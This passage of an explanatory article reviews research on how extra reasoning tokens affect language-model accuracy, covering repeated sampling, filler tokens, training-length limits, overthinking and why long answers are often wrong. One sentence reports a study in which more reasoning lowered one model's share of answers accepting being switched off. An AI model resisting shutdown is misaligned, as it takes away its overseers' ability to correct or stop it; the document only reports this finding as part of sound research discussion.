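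But reaching that 64% requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program that tests code or a proof checker. Picking one of the 20 attempts at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. Taking the most common answer may not help either, since the right answer will appear only once on average, and any wrong answer that appears three times will usually outnumber it.

Repeated attempts can produce a log-linear curve too. *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, an online guide to the subject, quotes a 2024 result by Brown and colleagues: as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, the chance that at least one was correct rose log-linearly. The formula alone doesn't give a straight line. For a single problem, it gives an S-shaped curve on a log scale, with most of the rise inside a hundredfold range. A mix of easy and hard problems can straighten the curve, as in this invented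 test with four equally large groups of problems:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Whole test | 2.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 68.2% | 90.8% |

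After the first step, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points because the model becomes likely to solve another group of problems, even though each attempt is no better than the ones before it. The straight line comes entirely from the spread of difficulty in the test, so the same model would produce a different curve on a test without that spread. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, the curve levels off below 100%.

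### Checking and correcting

A long chain of thought often contains several attempts, and the model has to judge them itself. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer reasoning helps when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. The paper compares two tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The first is the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Finding the equation takes search, but checking one is easy. The second is multiplying long numbers without a calculator, where the model was poor at checking its own work.

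After reinforcement learning with limits of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving on Countdown at budgets 8 to 16 times as large, but on multiplication, 16 times the compute improved accuracy by at most 2%. Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on worked multiplications that included checking steps, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After that, a larger budget helped with multiplication too. Since the task and the original model were the same, the result supports their explanation, although the worked examples may also have taught the model to multiply better.

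Setlur and colleagues' theory assumes that the model checks its answers perfectly. A short calculation shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose that a model keeps trying until one answer passes its own check. It accepts a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability w. If the attempts and checks are independent and the budget has no limit, then

final accuracy = pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

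Take p = 5% and r = 90%. If the model accepts 10% of wrong answers, its final accuracy is 32%. If it accepts only 1%, its final accuracy rises to 83%. Both are far better than 5%, but more tokens can't raise either figure further. That would take better guesses or better checks. Real models may do worse than this because they tend to repeat an answer once they have settled on it, as they did in the "Wait" experiments.

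### Does the text matter, or only its length?

To test whether extra tokens help just by giving the network more computation, researchers have replaced the chain of thought with filler, such as a row of dots. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest, and found no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported that transformers can learn to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with dots in place of reasoning, but only after very specific training.

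Newer models can use filler without such training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. When the model had to answer immediately, it got 45.2% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the question and the answer, it got 51.0%, and dots or meaningless Latin text worked about as well. Extending the numbers to 3,000 gave 50.2%, so the additional filler brought no further gain.

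With up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of these problems, so filler provided about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing from filler on these problems. On a set of arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although repeating the question ten times raised it to 68.3%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internal workings of two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler tokens. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points. Accuracy first rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off and fell at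 very long lengths.

Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values from the model's internal state at the dots. For sums of two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually present but the total was missing. To test whether the model relied on these values, the researchers copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question into another. The first question's answer then moved up the model's ranking of possible answers, from about 96th place to 11th in a test with a single fact. So the model uses the filler positions to calculate, even though the text there is meaningless.

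The model still calculated differently with filler than in written reasoning. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from layer to layer as when the model answered without filler, but spread over more positions. In a written solution, each value appeared right before the model wrote it down. This difference helps explain why filler improves accuracy so little. The next filler token is always a dot, whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer for further computation. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

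### Deep-thinking tokens

Tokens within an ordinary chain of thought also differ in how late in the network the model settles on them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* by converting the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and comparing it with the final prediction. If the two became similar only in about the last 15% of layers, they counted the token as a deep-thinking token. In one answer, the model settled early on words such as "and" but late on the results after a plus or equals sign.

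Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question from each of eight model variants on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and GPQA Diamond. They sorted the answers into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups. They then did the same with the deep-thinking ratio, the share of an answer's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for length and 0.683 for the ratio.

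Length correlated positively with accuracy in only three of the 32 combinations of model and test. All three involved gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where it may be more likely to stop too soon. The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively in two combinations, and its average correlation was only slightly higher than that of self-certainty (0.605), an existing measure of how confident a model is in its own text.

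These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each comes from only five points, and averaging within groups removes most of the scatter between individual answers. The groups also mix easy questions with hard ones, so difficulty may explain much of the negative correlation for length.

The ratio measures the share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer, not their total number. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, it varied only from about 0.135 to 0.18 across the groups, while length varied from roughly 2,500 to 10,000 tokens. The longest answers must therefore have contained more deep-thinking tokens than the shortest, yet they were less accurate. The study gives good reason to doubt that a token count measures useful work, but it doesn't establish that a higher share of deep-thinking tokens makes an answer correct.

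### Do models write more when a problem is harder?

If a model matched its effort to the problem, token counts would at least indicate difficulty. The Omni-MATH results fit this, since answers were longer on harder tiers, and so do GPT-5.2's results on the BAPO problems. Tests that measure difficulty in other ways have given weaker support.

*Performative Thinking?* trained transformers from scratch on step-by-step traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes. The exact number of operations A* needs for each maze is known. Even on trivial mazes with no obstacles, the models often wrote very long traces and sometimes never reached a solution. On unfamiliar mazes, trace length followed the true number of operations only loosely, and mostly where the maze resembled the training examples. These were small special-purpose models, so the result may not carry over to large reasoning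 models.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether large models could decide if any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Verma compared two families of formulas that look similar but differ in the length of the proofs they require. A standard solving program hit up to 51 times as many dead ends on the hard family as on the easy one.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, the only reasoning model that gave enough usable answers, did not reliably use more tokens on the hard family. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, its median was 8,385 tokens on hard formulas and 9,998 on easy ones. With twice the cap and larger formulas, the medians were 19,976 and 17,889, a difference that could be due to chance. It used the most tokens on a third family, random formulas with no solution, which were the easiest unsolvable formulas for the solver. All 28 usable responses on that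 family reached the 16,384-token cap, and accuracy was 3.6%.

These findings don't really conflict with those on serial computation. GPT-5.2 probably solves the path problem by a graph search, so it writes more when there are more links. Nemotron may work very differently from the solver, in which case the solver's dead ends are a poor guide to how much Nemotron should write. A model's token count depends on its method and how efficiently it applies that method, and the count can be high on an easy problem if the model picks a bad method.

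### Why the gains often stop near the training length

Most open models of early 2025 did not keep improving when they had more tokens for searching and checking. Setlur and colleagues tested several of them on AIME 2025 with budgets of up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets. Accuracy hardly changed between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the gains stop. First, an attempt during reinforcement learning earns a reward only if it finishes within the training token limit, so models learn to finish within that limit even on problems that need more tokens. Second, a model that continues past the limit has to work from a longer text than any it saw in training, and it often becomes repetitive.

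The token limit used in training can affect a model's behaviour even when the test limit is generous. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes models trained on maths with different token limits and then tested with the same cap of 4,096 tokens. The differences between the models remained, so they came mainly from training. Answers kept getting longer as training went on when the training limit was 4,096 tokens, but models trained with a tight limit eventually learned to answer with little reasoning.

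In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) uses this limit to draw a general distinction between models. Some gain from extra compute only up to the most they used per task in training. Others keep gaining beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per task extrapolates if it still improves at a million.

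Since one unusually long training task would distort this definition, Tillman measures from a point N, chosen so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier curve would predict:

slope = actual gain beyond N / predicted gain beyond N

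If the earlier curve predicts a rise from 60% to 70% and the model reaches 65%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 means the gains stop at N.

Tillman sees "pretty good evidence" that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the models whose gains stop. He thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the twelve months before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. He points out that outsiders can't see how much compute a company used per task in training, so they usually can't tell what N is. The FrontierMath gains beyond a million tokens might come from extrapolation, or the models might have trained on tasks of that size.

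Models with published training budgets are easier to judge. Setlur and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training budget. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason for a while, write a summary of one or two paragraphs, discard the reasoning and start again from the summary. Its training budget was 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT rose from 40% at that budget to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens. The summaries also helped without special training, but less.

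The score counts only the answer from the last round, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer it later abandons. This makes the gain more convincing than if any correct submission counted. It is less clear whether the gain is a 32-fold extrapolation, because no single stretch of reasoning is longer than those in training. Training also started some attempts from stored summaries of earlier rounds, so the model had practice at continuing long work.

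Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as maths and computer security, where incremental progress is easy to recognise. Tillman also thinks extrapolation will spread to other fields as models get better at judging small differences in quality.

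## When do extra tokens make answers worse?

A larger token budget can make a model less accurate if the model uses the extra tokens to replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) builds a theory of token budgets on the assumption that this doesn't happen. Its reason is that a model with a large budget can always write the same short answer it would have written with a small one, but nothing makes the model do so.

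Researchers call it overthinking when extra reasoning makes a model's answers worse. As a causal claim, this means the model would have answered more of the same questions correctly if it had reasoned for less time. A long wrong answer doesn't prove this, because a shorter one might have been wrong too. Testing the claim requires making the model reason for longer and checking whether accuracy falls, a result known as inverse scaling.

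### Questions designed to mislead

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from 2025, all since superseded. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and three with downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Longer reasoning did not clearly reduce accuracy on standard school arithmetic, so the researchers wrote questions on which they expected it to.

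The researchers compared accuracy at different reasoning lengths in two ways. In the assigned-budget runs, the prompt gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and told it to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. They compared average accuracy at each budget. In the free-length runs, the prompt mentioned no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked each question's five answers by length. They compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers with that of all the second-shortest, and so on up to the longest.

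In one task, Misleading Math, the model must count two things. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange but don't know their varieties. A friend gives you a riddle in which there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. How many fruits do you have? The answer is two, and the probability is irrelevant. Some versions contain five such distractors.

Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning on these questions. The reasoning focused on the irrelevant details, turned to the simple answer, then returned to the details and ended in a wrong answer. The models often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. That approach works well on most maths exams, where the numbers in a question are usually needed to solve it.

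With assigned reasoning budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on Misleading Math fell from nearly 100% without reasoning to about 85–90% with long reasoning. It fell to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of Python code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on Misleading Math. On the Python version, it was lower overall but improved with more reasoning.

The OpenAI models had a different weakness. One variant imitates the birthday paradox. It gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models often tried to apply the solution to the birthday paradox. With assigned budgets, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, probably because they made the resemblance less obvious. This mistake seems to depend more on how the question is framed than on how long the model reasons.

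Another task was to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study and sleep. In the real data, grades had a correlation of 0.73 with study and −0.10 with sleep. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with study and 0.30 with sleep. At the smallest reasoning budget these became 0.30 and 0.53, and at the largest 0.22 and 0.57. Reasoning made the model rely more on sleep, the weaker clue, but most of the change came from turning reasoning on rather than making it longer. Giving the model 16 other students' details and grades largely fixed the problem, and the correlation with study then stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 at every budget.

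The last main task was a set of 200 zebra puzzles, where solvers use a long list of clues to work out, for example, who sits where and eats what. The two ways of controlling length gave opposite results on these puzzles. The table counts models whose performance clearly changed, by the paper's criteria, as reasoning got longer. The grades row covers only the version of that task without examples.

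| Task | Assigned budgets | Free lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | 3 worse, 3 better | 7 worse |
| Misleading Python | 3 worse, 3 better | 2 worse |
| Predicting grades | 4 worse, 1 better | 2 worse |
| Zebra puzzles | 4 better | 9 worse |

As the assigned reasoning budget grew, performance got worse in 10 of the 36 combinations of model and task and better in 11, even though the tasks were chosen to expose inverse scaling. All three Claude models got worse on both counting tasks, so the harm depends heavily on the model.

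Gema and colleagues also asked the models questions about AI safety. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These questions measure stated preferences, so the results don't show whether more reasoning makes answers less accurate.

### Does length cause the errors, or does confusion cause both?

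A model that gets confused may write more and also be more likely to answer wrongly. In that case, long answers will be less accurate even if their length does no harm, and cutting them short won't help.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a question are confused, and these are always longer than the clear ones. Confused attempts are right 20% of the time and clear attempts 95% of the time. If five attempts are ranked by length, the shortest is almost always clear, so it is right 95% of the time. The longest is confused whenever at least one of the five is, which happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), so it is right 45% of the time. Accuracy falls by 50 points from the shortest attempt to the longest, even though length itself has no effect on accuracy.

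This objection applies to the free-length runs. Ranking answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for differences between attempts. The largest drop in the paper comes from these runs. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. It showed no such fall with assigned budgets. The same objection applies to the nine declines on zebra puzzles. Gema and colleagues found that the longest solutions to these puzzles were full of second-guessing and unfocused testing of hypotheses, which could be a cause of the errors or a symptom of being stuck.

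The objection does not explain the drops in accuracy when budgets are assigned, because each point on the chart then averages all the answers at one budget, including any confused ones. If accuracy is lower at a larger budget, either the change of budget or chance caused the drop.

Still, raising the budget also changes the instructions. A prompt that insists on thousands of tokens for a question about two fruits may suggest that the question has a catch. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a milder prompt, which told the model that it didn't need to use its whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math as the budget grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also got worse on 200 questions with more natural distractors, written by a newer Claude model. Extra tokens therefore do seem to make these models less accurate on this kind of question, though mentioning a large budget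 may explain some of the decline.

### Forcing a model to keep going

Another way to make a model reason for longer is to stop it from finishing. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* by repeatedly adding "Wait", as was done with s1. They tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

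The same model's accuracy also rose and then fell on MATH-500. It gained about 1.5 points when the average response grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, but at about 16,000 tokens it had dropped to 78.3%, below its normal 83.2%. Ghosal and colleagues report the same pattern for all three models on both tests and on AIME 2024.

Confusion can't explain these drops in accuracy, because the researchers made the model continue on every question. But forcing a model to continue is different from giving it a larger token budget. These models had learned to stop when they were done, and adding "Wait" at that point may suggest that the answer is wrong. Larger models may also be less affected, since the 32-billion-parameter models in Wu's tests showed no such clear decline.

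Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward follows another bell curve centred on the right answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and s² is the sum of the two variances, then

average reward = 1/√(2πs²) × exp(−d²/(2s²))

The chance of landing near the right answer is largest when the spread of the model's answers, s, equals d, the distance between its typical answer and the right one. If the typical answer is far off, a wider spread helps at first because more answers land near the right one by luck. Once s exceeds d, widening the spread sends more answers too far away. If the typical answer is close enough that s exceeds d from the start, any extra spread lowers the chance of landing near the right answer.

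The measurements partly support this. On GSM8K, the entropy of the smallest model's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is like going from nearly always giving one answer to choosing among about 16 equally likely ones. A model whose answers vary this much will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

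The paper goes too far in calling the early gains an illusion. Maths answers get no partial credit, so average accuracy is how often the model gives the right answer. If accuracy rises from 82.2% to 87.3%, the user gets more right answers, regardless of how the spread changed.

Ghosal and colleagues also used the same number of tokens on separate attempts and took the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for roughly 40 normal attempts, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal attempt, while using the tokens on repeated "Wait"s lowered it by 11.8 points. Forced continuation was clearly the worse use of tokens for these small models, but separate attempts aren't better everywhere, as the FrontierMath results showed.

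### The 16,000-token peak on Humanity's Last Exam

McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens because an earlier paper reported that accuracy on HLE peaks at that budget. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors described HLE in that paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It charts accuracy against output tokens for six models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, o4-mini and o3. The chart groups each model's answers by length, with each group about twice as long as the one before. Accuracy rises roughly log-linearly up to about 2^14 (16,384) tokens, and then falls.

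The horizontal axis, which the caption calls a "reasoning token budget", shows how many tokens the models generated, including the visible answer, rather than a length assigned in advance. The answers longer than 16,384 tokens are mostly to different questions from the shorter ones, and those questions are probably harder. We therefore can't tell from the chart whether stopping at 16,000 tokens would have improved those longer answers.

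The rise in accuracy before the peak may also come from differences between questions. About 41% of HLE questions are mathematics, and some others test obscure facts that a model either knows or doesn't. If models write more on the maths questions and also get more of them right, accuracy will rise with length even if the extra tokens don't help.

Even if accuracy in a single call really does peak at some length, runs of several million tokens could still bring gains. For example, a model might answer a hard question correctly 10% of the time in a call of 16,000 tokens, but only 8% of the time in a call of 32,000. Ten independent calls of 16,000 tokens would still produce at least one correct answer 65% of the time.

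The long HLE runs worked much more like the ten calls, since nearly all of their gain beyond 64,000 tokens came from later submissions. They therefore provide no evidence about the best length for one chain of thought.

### How common is harm on hard questions?

Most experiments that vary the token budget on hard maths and science have found that accuracy rises or levels off as the budget grows. On AIME, stopping models early lowered their scores, whereas overthinking would predict an increase. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in olympiad programming. Both gpt-oss models and an updated DeepSeek-R1 kept improving up to their token limits, while Qwen3-235B levelled off at about 48,000 tokens. Some of these gains will have come from cutting off fewer answers, but accuracy showed no sign of declining.

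Long answers to hard questions are often wrong, but this alone doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the errors. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest. Average token use rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 to 20,000–61,000 across the models in the study. Because the puzzles got harder as token counts rose, difficulty can explain both trends.

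Extra reasoning may be wasted more often than it is harmful. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which models' reflection on their own work mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it. There are exceptions, such as the HealthBench runs by McFadyen and colleagues, in which models often abandoned a correct answer.

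Extra tokens can also increase hallucinations, or made-up answers, even when accuracy rises. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with thinking on and off on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 29.1% to 48.1%, apparently because the model attempted more questions instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from 20.1% to 41.4% and hallucinations falling from 24.5% to 14.9%.

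On hard maths and science questions, a clear fall in overall accuracy seems uncommon when a model can decide when to stop. Even if overall accuracy holds steady, a model can get some questions wrong at a larger budget that it got right at a smaller one. The clearest harm occurred on counting questions that models could answer almost perfectly without reasoning. They had little to gain from thinking, and the questions contained plenty of irrelevant detail to distract them. On hard maths questions, by contrast, models usually do badly without reasoning. The experiments that induced overthinking used models from 2025, so the drops in accuracy may not be the same size in models from late 2026.

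## Why are a model's longest answers so often wrong?

When one model answers many questions at the same setting, its longest answers tend to be its least accurate, even though a larger token budget usually raises accuracy. This may be because harder questions, which the model gets wrong more often, also draw longer answers. The model may also keep writing when it is stuck, which makes its failures longer than its successes. Or the extra text may lower accuracy by giving the model more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Stopping sooner would make the model more accurate only if this last explanation is true.

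### The fall in accuracy on Omni-MATH

In February 2025, Ballon and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy fell with length for o1-mini and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that have since been superseded. Each model answered the Omni-MATH problems, and o3-mini did so at both medium and high effort. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on several things at once:

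log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × tokens + tier effect + domain effect

Here P is the probability that an answer is right. The tier effect is a separate constant for each of the four difficulty tiers, and the domain effect is a separate constant for each branch of maths, such as geometry. With these constants included, β₁ measures how length relates to accuracy among answers to problems in the same tier and branch. If β₁ is negative, longer answers are less likely to be right. The last column of the table shows β₁ as an average change in accuracy.

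| Model | β₁ per 1,000 tokens, without controls | β₁ per 1,000 tokens, with controls | Change in accuracy per 1,000 tokens, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −0.185 | −0.161 | −3.16 points |
| o3-mini, medium | −0.125 | −0.108 | −1.96 points |
| o3-mini, high | −0.058 | −0.051 | −0.81 points |

Adding the controls shrank β₁ by only 12% to 14%. Either difficulty explains little of the fall in accuracy, or the tiers measure difficulty badly. There is good reason to suspect the tiers, since each covers about a quarter of the problems, or around a thousand, and these can differ a lot. The tiers also rest on Omni-MATH's difficulty ratings, which need not match how hard the problems are for a model. GPT-4o did better on the top tier than on the two middle ones. Ballon and colleagues got similar results with the original 0-to-10 ratings, but a finer scale doesn't fix that mismatch.

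Suppose half the problems in a tier take a model 2,000 tokens each and it gets 90% of them right, while the other half take 8,000 tokens each and it gets 30% right. Within that tier, accuracy falls by 10 points per 1,000 tokens, even if length makes no difference on any single problem. The regression therefore removes only part of the effect of difficulty. It also can't be used to determine whether the model kept writing because it was stuck or the extra text led it into errors, both of which Ballon and colleagues mention as possible explanations.

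Truncation may have steepened the fall too. The researchers capped o1-mini and medium-effort o3-mini at 25,000 tokens and high-effort o3-mini at 100,000, and an answer cut off at the cap is very long and wrong. The regression also has about 5,500 rows for 4,428 problems, apparently because problems in two branches appear twice. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

The flatter slope at high effort doesn't show that o3-mini used its tokens better. On the problems it solved, it wrote slightly more than twice as much at high effort as at medium. Doubling the length of every answer would by itself halve the slope, from 1.96 points to 0.98, which would account for most of the drop to 0.81. Ballon and colleagues make the same point. Answer length can't explain the difference between o1-mini and medium-effort o3-mini, though, because their answers were about equally long.

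### Comparing answers to the same question

A better way to control for difficulty is to ask a model the same question many times. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 answers per question from four models with downloadable weights. The maths questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT, 30 from each. For each question, they compared the answers with the shortest and longest chains of thought and one picked at random. They left out answers still unfinished at 32,768 tokens, so truncation can't explain the results.

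| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The shortest answers beat randomly chosen ones by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. The smallest of these gains amounts to two questions out of 90. On AIME 2025 alone, QwQ-32B's shortest answers did worse than its random ones, at 66.7% against 72.3%. The longest answers, however, did worse than random ones for every model on every test, including GPQA Diamond. So the evidence that unusually long answers are worse is stronger than the evidence that the shortest are best.

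Other work has also found that the most accurate answers are often short but not the shortest. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. When they ranked the answers to each question by length, accuracy peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest answer in three of the four combinations of model and test.

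DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar rise and fall when researchers sampled 50 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. On several problems, accuracy rose with answer length, peaked and then dropped. The pattern held for the test as a whole once the researchers rescaled the answer lengths for each problem to run from 0 to 1. They also gave the model long multiplication problems, where accuracy rose and then fell with answer length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits. The model was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve.

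*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports the same dependence on difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed with length on questions that were easy or nearly impossible for the model. On questions it could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. The way the paper measures length may have produced part of that peak. It measures how far each answer's length is from the average length of correct answers to the same question, then scales that distance by how much the correct answers vary in length. If a question has only a few correct answers, their lengths always fall close to their own average on this scale, while the lengths of wrong answers can fall anywhere.

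*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest set of models. The researchers collected 16 answers per question from ten models, on 300 problems from US maths competitions and all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each answer, and did the same with correctness. They then correlated the two adjusted measures, leaving out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The correlation was negative for most models on both tests, meaning that longer answers to the same question tended to be wrong more often. This pattern was most consistent on the harder maths problems and mixed on the easier ones.

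Question difficulty can't explain any of these results, but it matters a great deal when questions are pooled. Hassid and colleagues sorted the maths questions into thirds by each model's success rate, and the models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third as on the easiest. DeepSeek-R1-0528's correct answers averaged 23,000 tokens on the hardest third, compared with 13,000 on the easiest. The models needed long answers to solve the hard questions at all, so the finding that correct answers are shorter doesn't mean a model should always write little.

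On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, right and wrong answers were about equally long. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 17,900 tokens on both. A likely reason is that GPQA is multiple choice with four options. A model that fails to work out the answer can still guess right a quarter of the time, whereas a guess on a maths competition problem is almost always wrong. Lucky guesses on GPQA would put some long, failed attempts among the correct answers.

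### A model that stops when it succeeds

Even on a single question, some attempts take longer than others by chance. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 0.2 probability of solving a problem in each block of 2,000 tokens and stop as soon as it succeeds. If it has no solution after five blocks, it stops and guesses wrongly.

| Length of answer | Share of all answers | Accuracy at this length | Overall accuracy with the limit set here |
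|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.0% | 100% | 36.0% |
| 6,000 tokens | 12.8% | 100% | 48.8% |
| 8,000 tokens | 10.2% | 100% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 41.0% | 20% | 67.2% |

The last column assumes that the model guesses wrongly whenever it reaches the limit without a solution. In the third column, where the limit is five blocks, every shorter answer is right, but only 20% of the longest are. Someone who saw only that column might cut the model off at 8,000 tokens, which would lower its accuracy from 67% to 59%. The fifth block looks bad because the model reaches it only on problems it hasn't yet solved, but it solves a fifth of them there.

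In a straight-line fit to the model's answers, accuracy falls by about 10 points per 1,000 tokens. But raising the limit from four blocks to five adds 8.2 points of accuracy for an average of 819 extra tokens, so the true effect is a gain of 10 points per 1,000.

Comparing answers to the same question would not reveal the mistake, since all the answers in this example are to the same question. Out of 20 answers, the shortest would almost always be right, a random one would be right 67% of the time, and the longest 20% of the time. Hassid and colleagues found the same ordering, but in this example the model's extra tokens never do any harm. The ordering also doesn't require the reasoning in some attempts to be more confused than in others, because every attempt starts with the same chance of success.

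Reasoning models seem to keep going when they are stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares models with people on H-ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Five reasoning models wrote more when they failed than when they succeeded, while people spent slightly less time when they failed. The models also tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlation was weak (0.16 to 0.30).

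Training may explain why models persist. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, analyse a simplified model that solves a problem once K of its steps have succeeded. Each attempted step succeeds with a fixed probability, and the model earns a reward only for solving the problem. Since there is no penalty for length, another attempt can only raise the expected reward. They prove that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, so the best strategy is never to give up. In practice, a model has to stop when it reaches the limit on how much text it can hold.

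The proof assumes that the model never loses progress, and therefore that extra text does no harm. It also covers only rewards that ignore length. Training with a length penalty, as with DeepSeek-V4, encourages models to give up sooner, which could make the difference in length between their right and wrong answers smaller.

Unlike the invented model, which always detects when it has succeeded, a real model sometimes stops early because it misidentifies an unfinished solution as complete. Some very short answers will then be wrong too, which would make accuracy rise before it falls.

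### Do wrong turns cause more errors?

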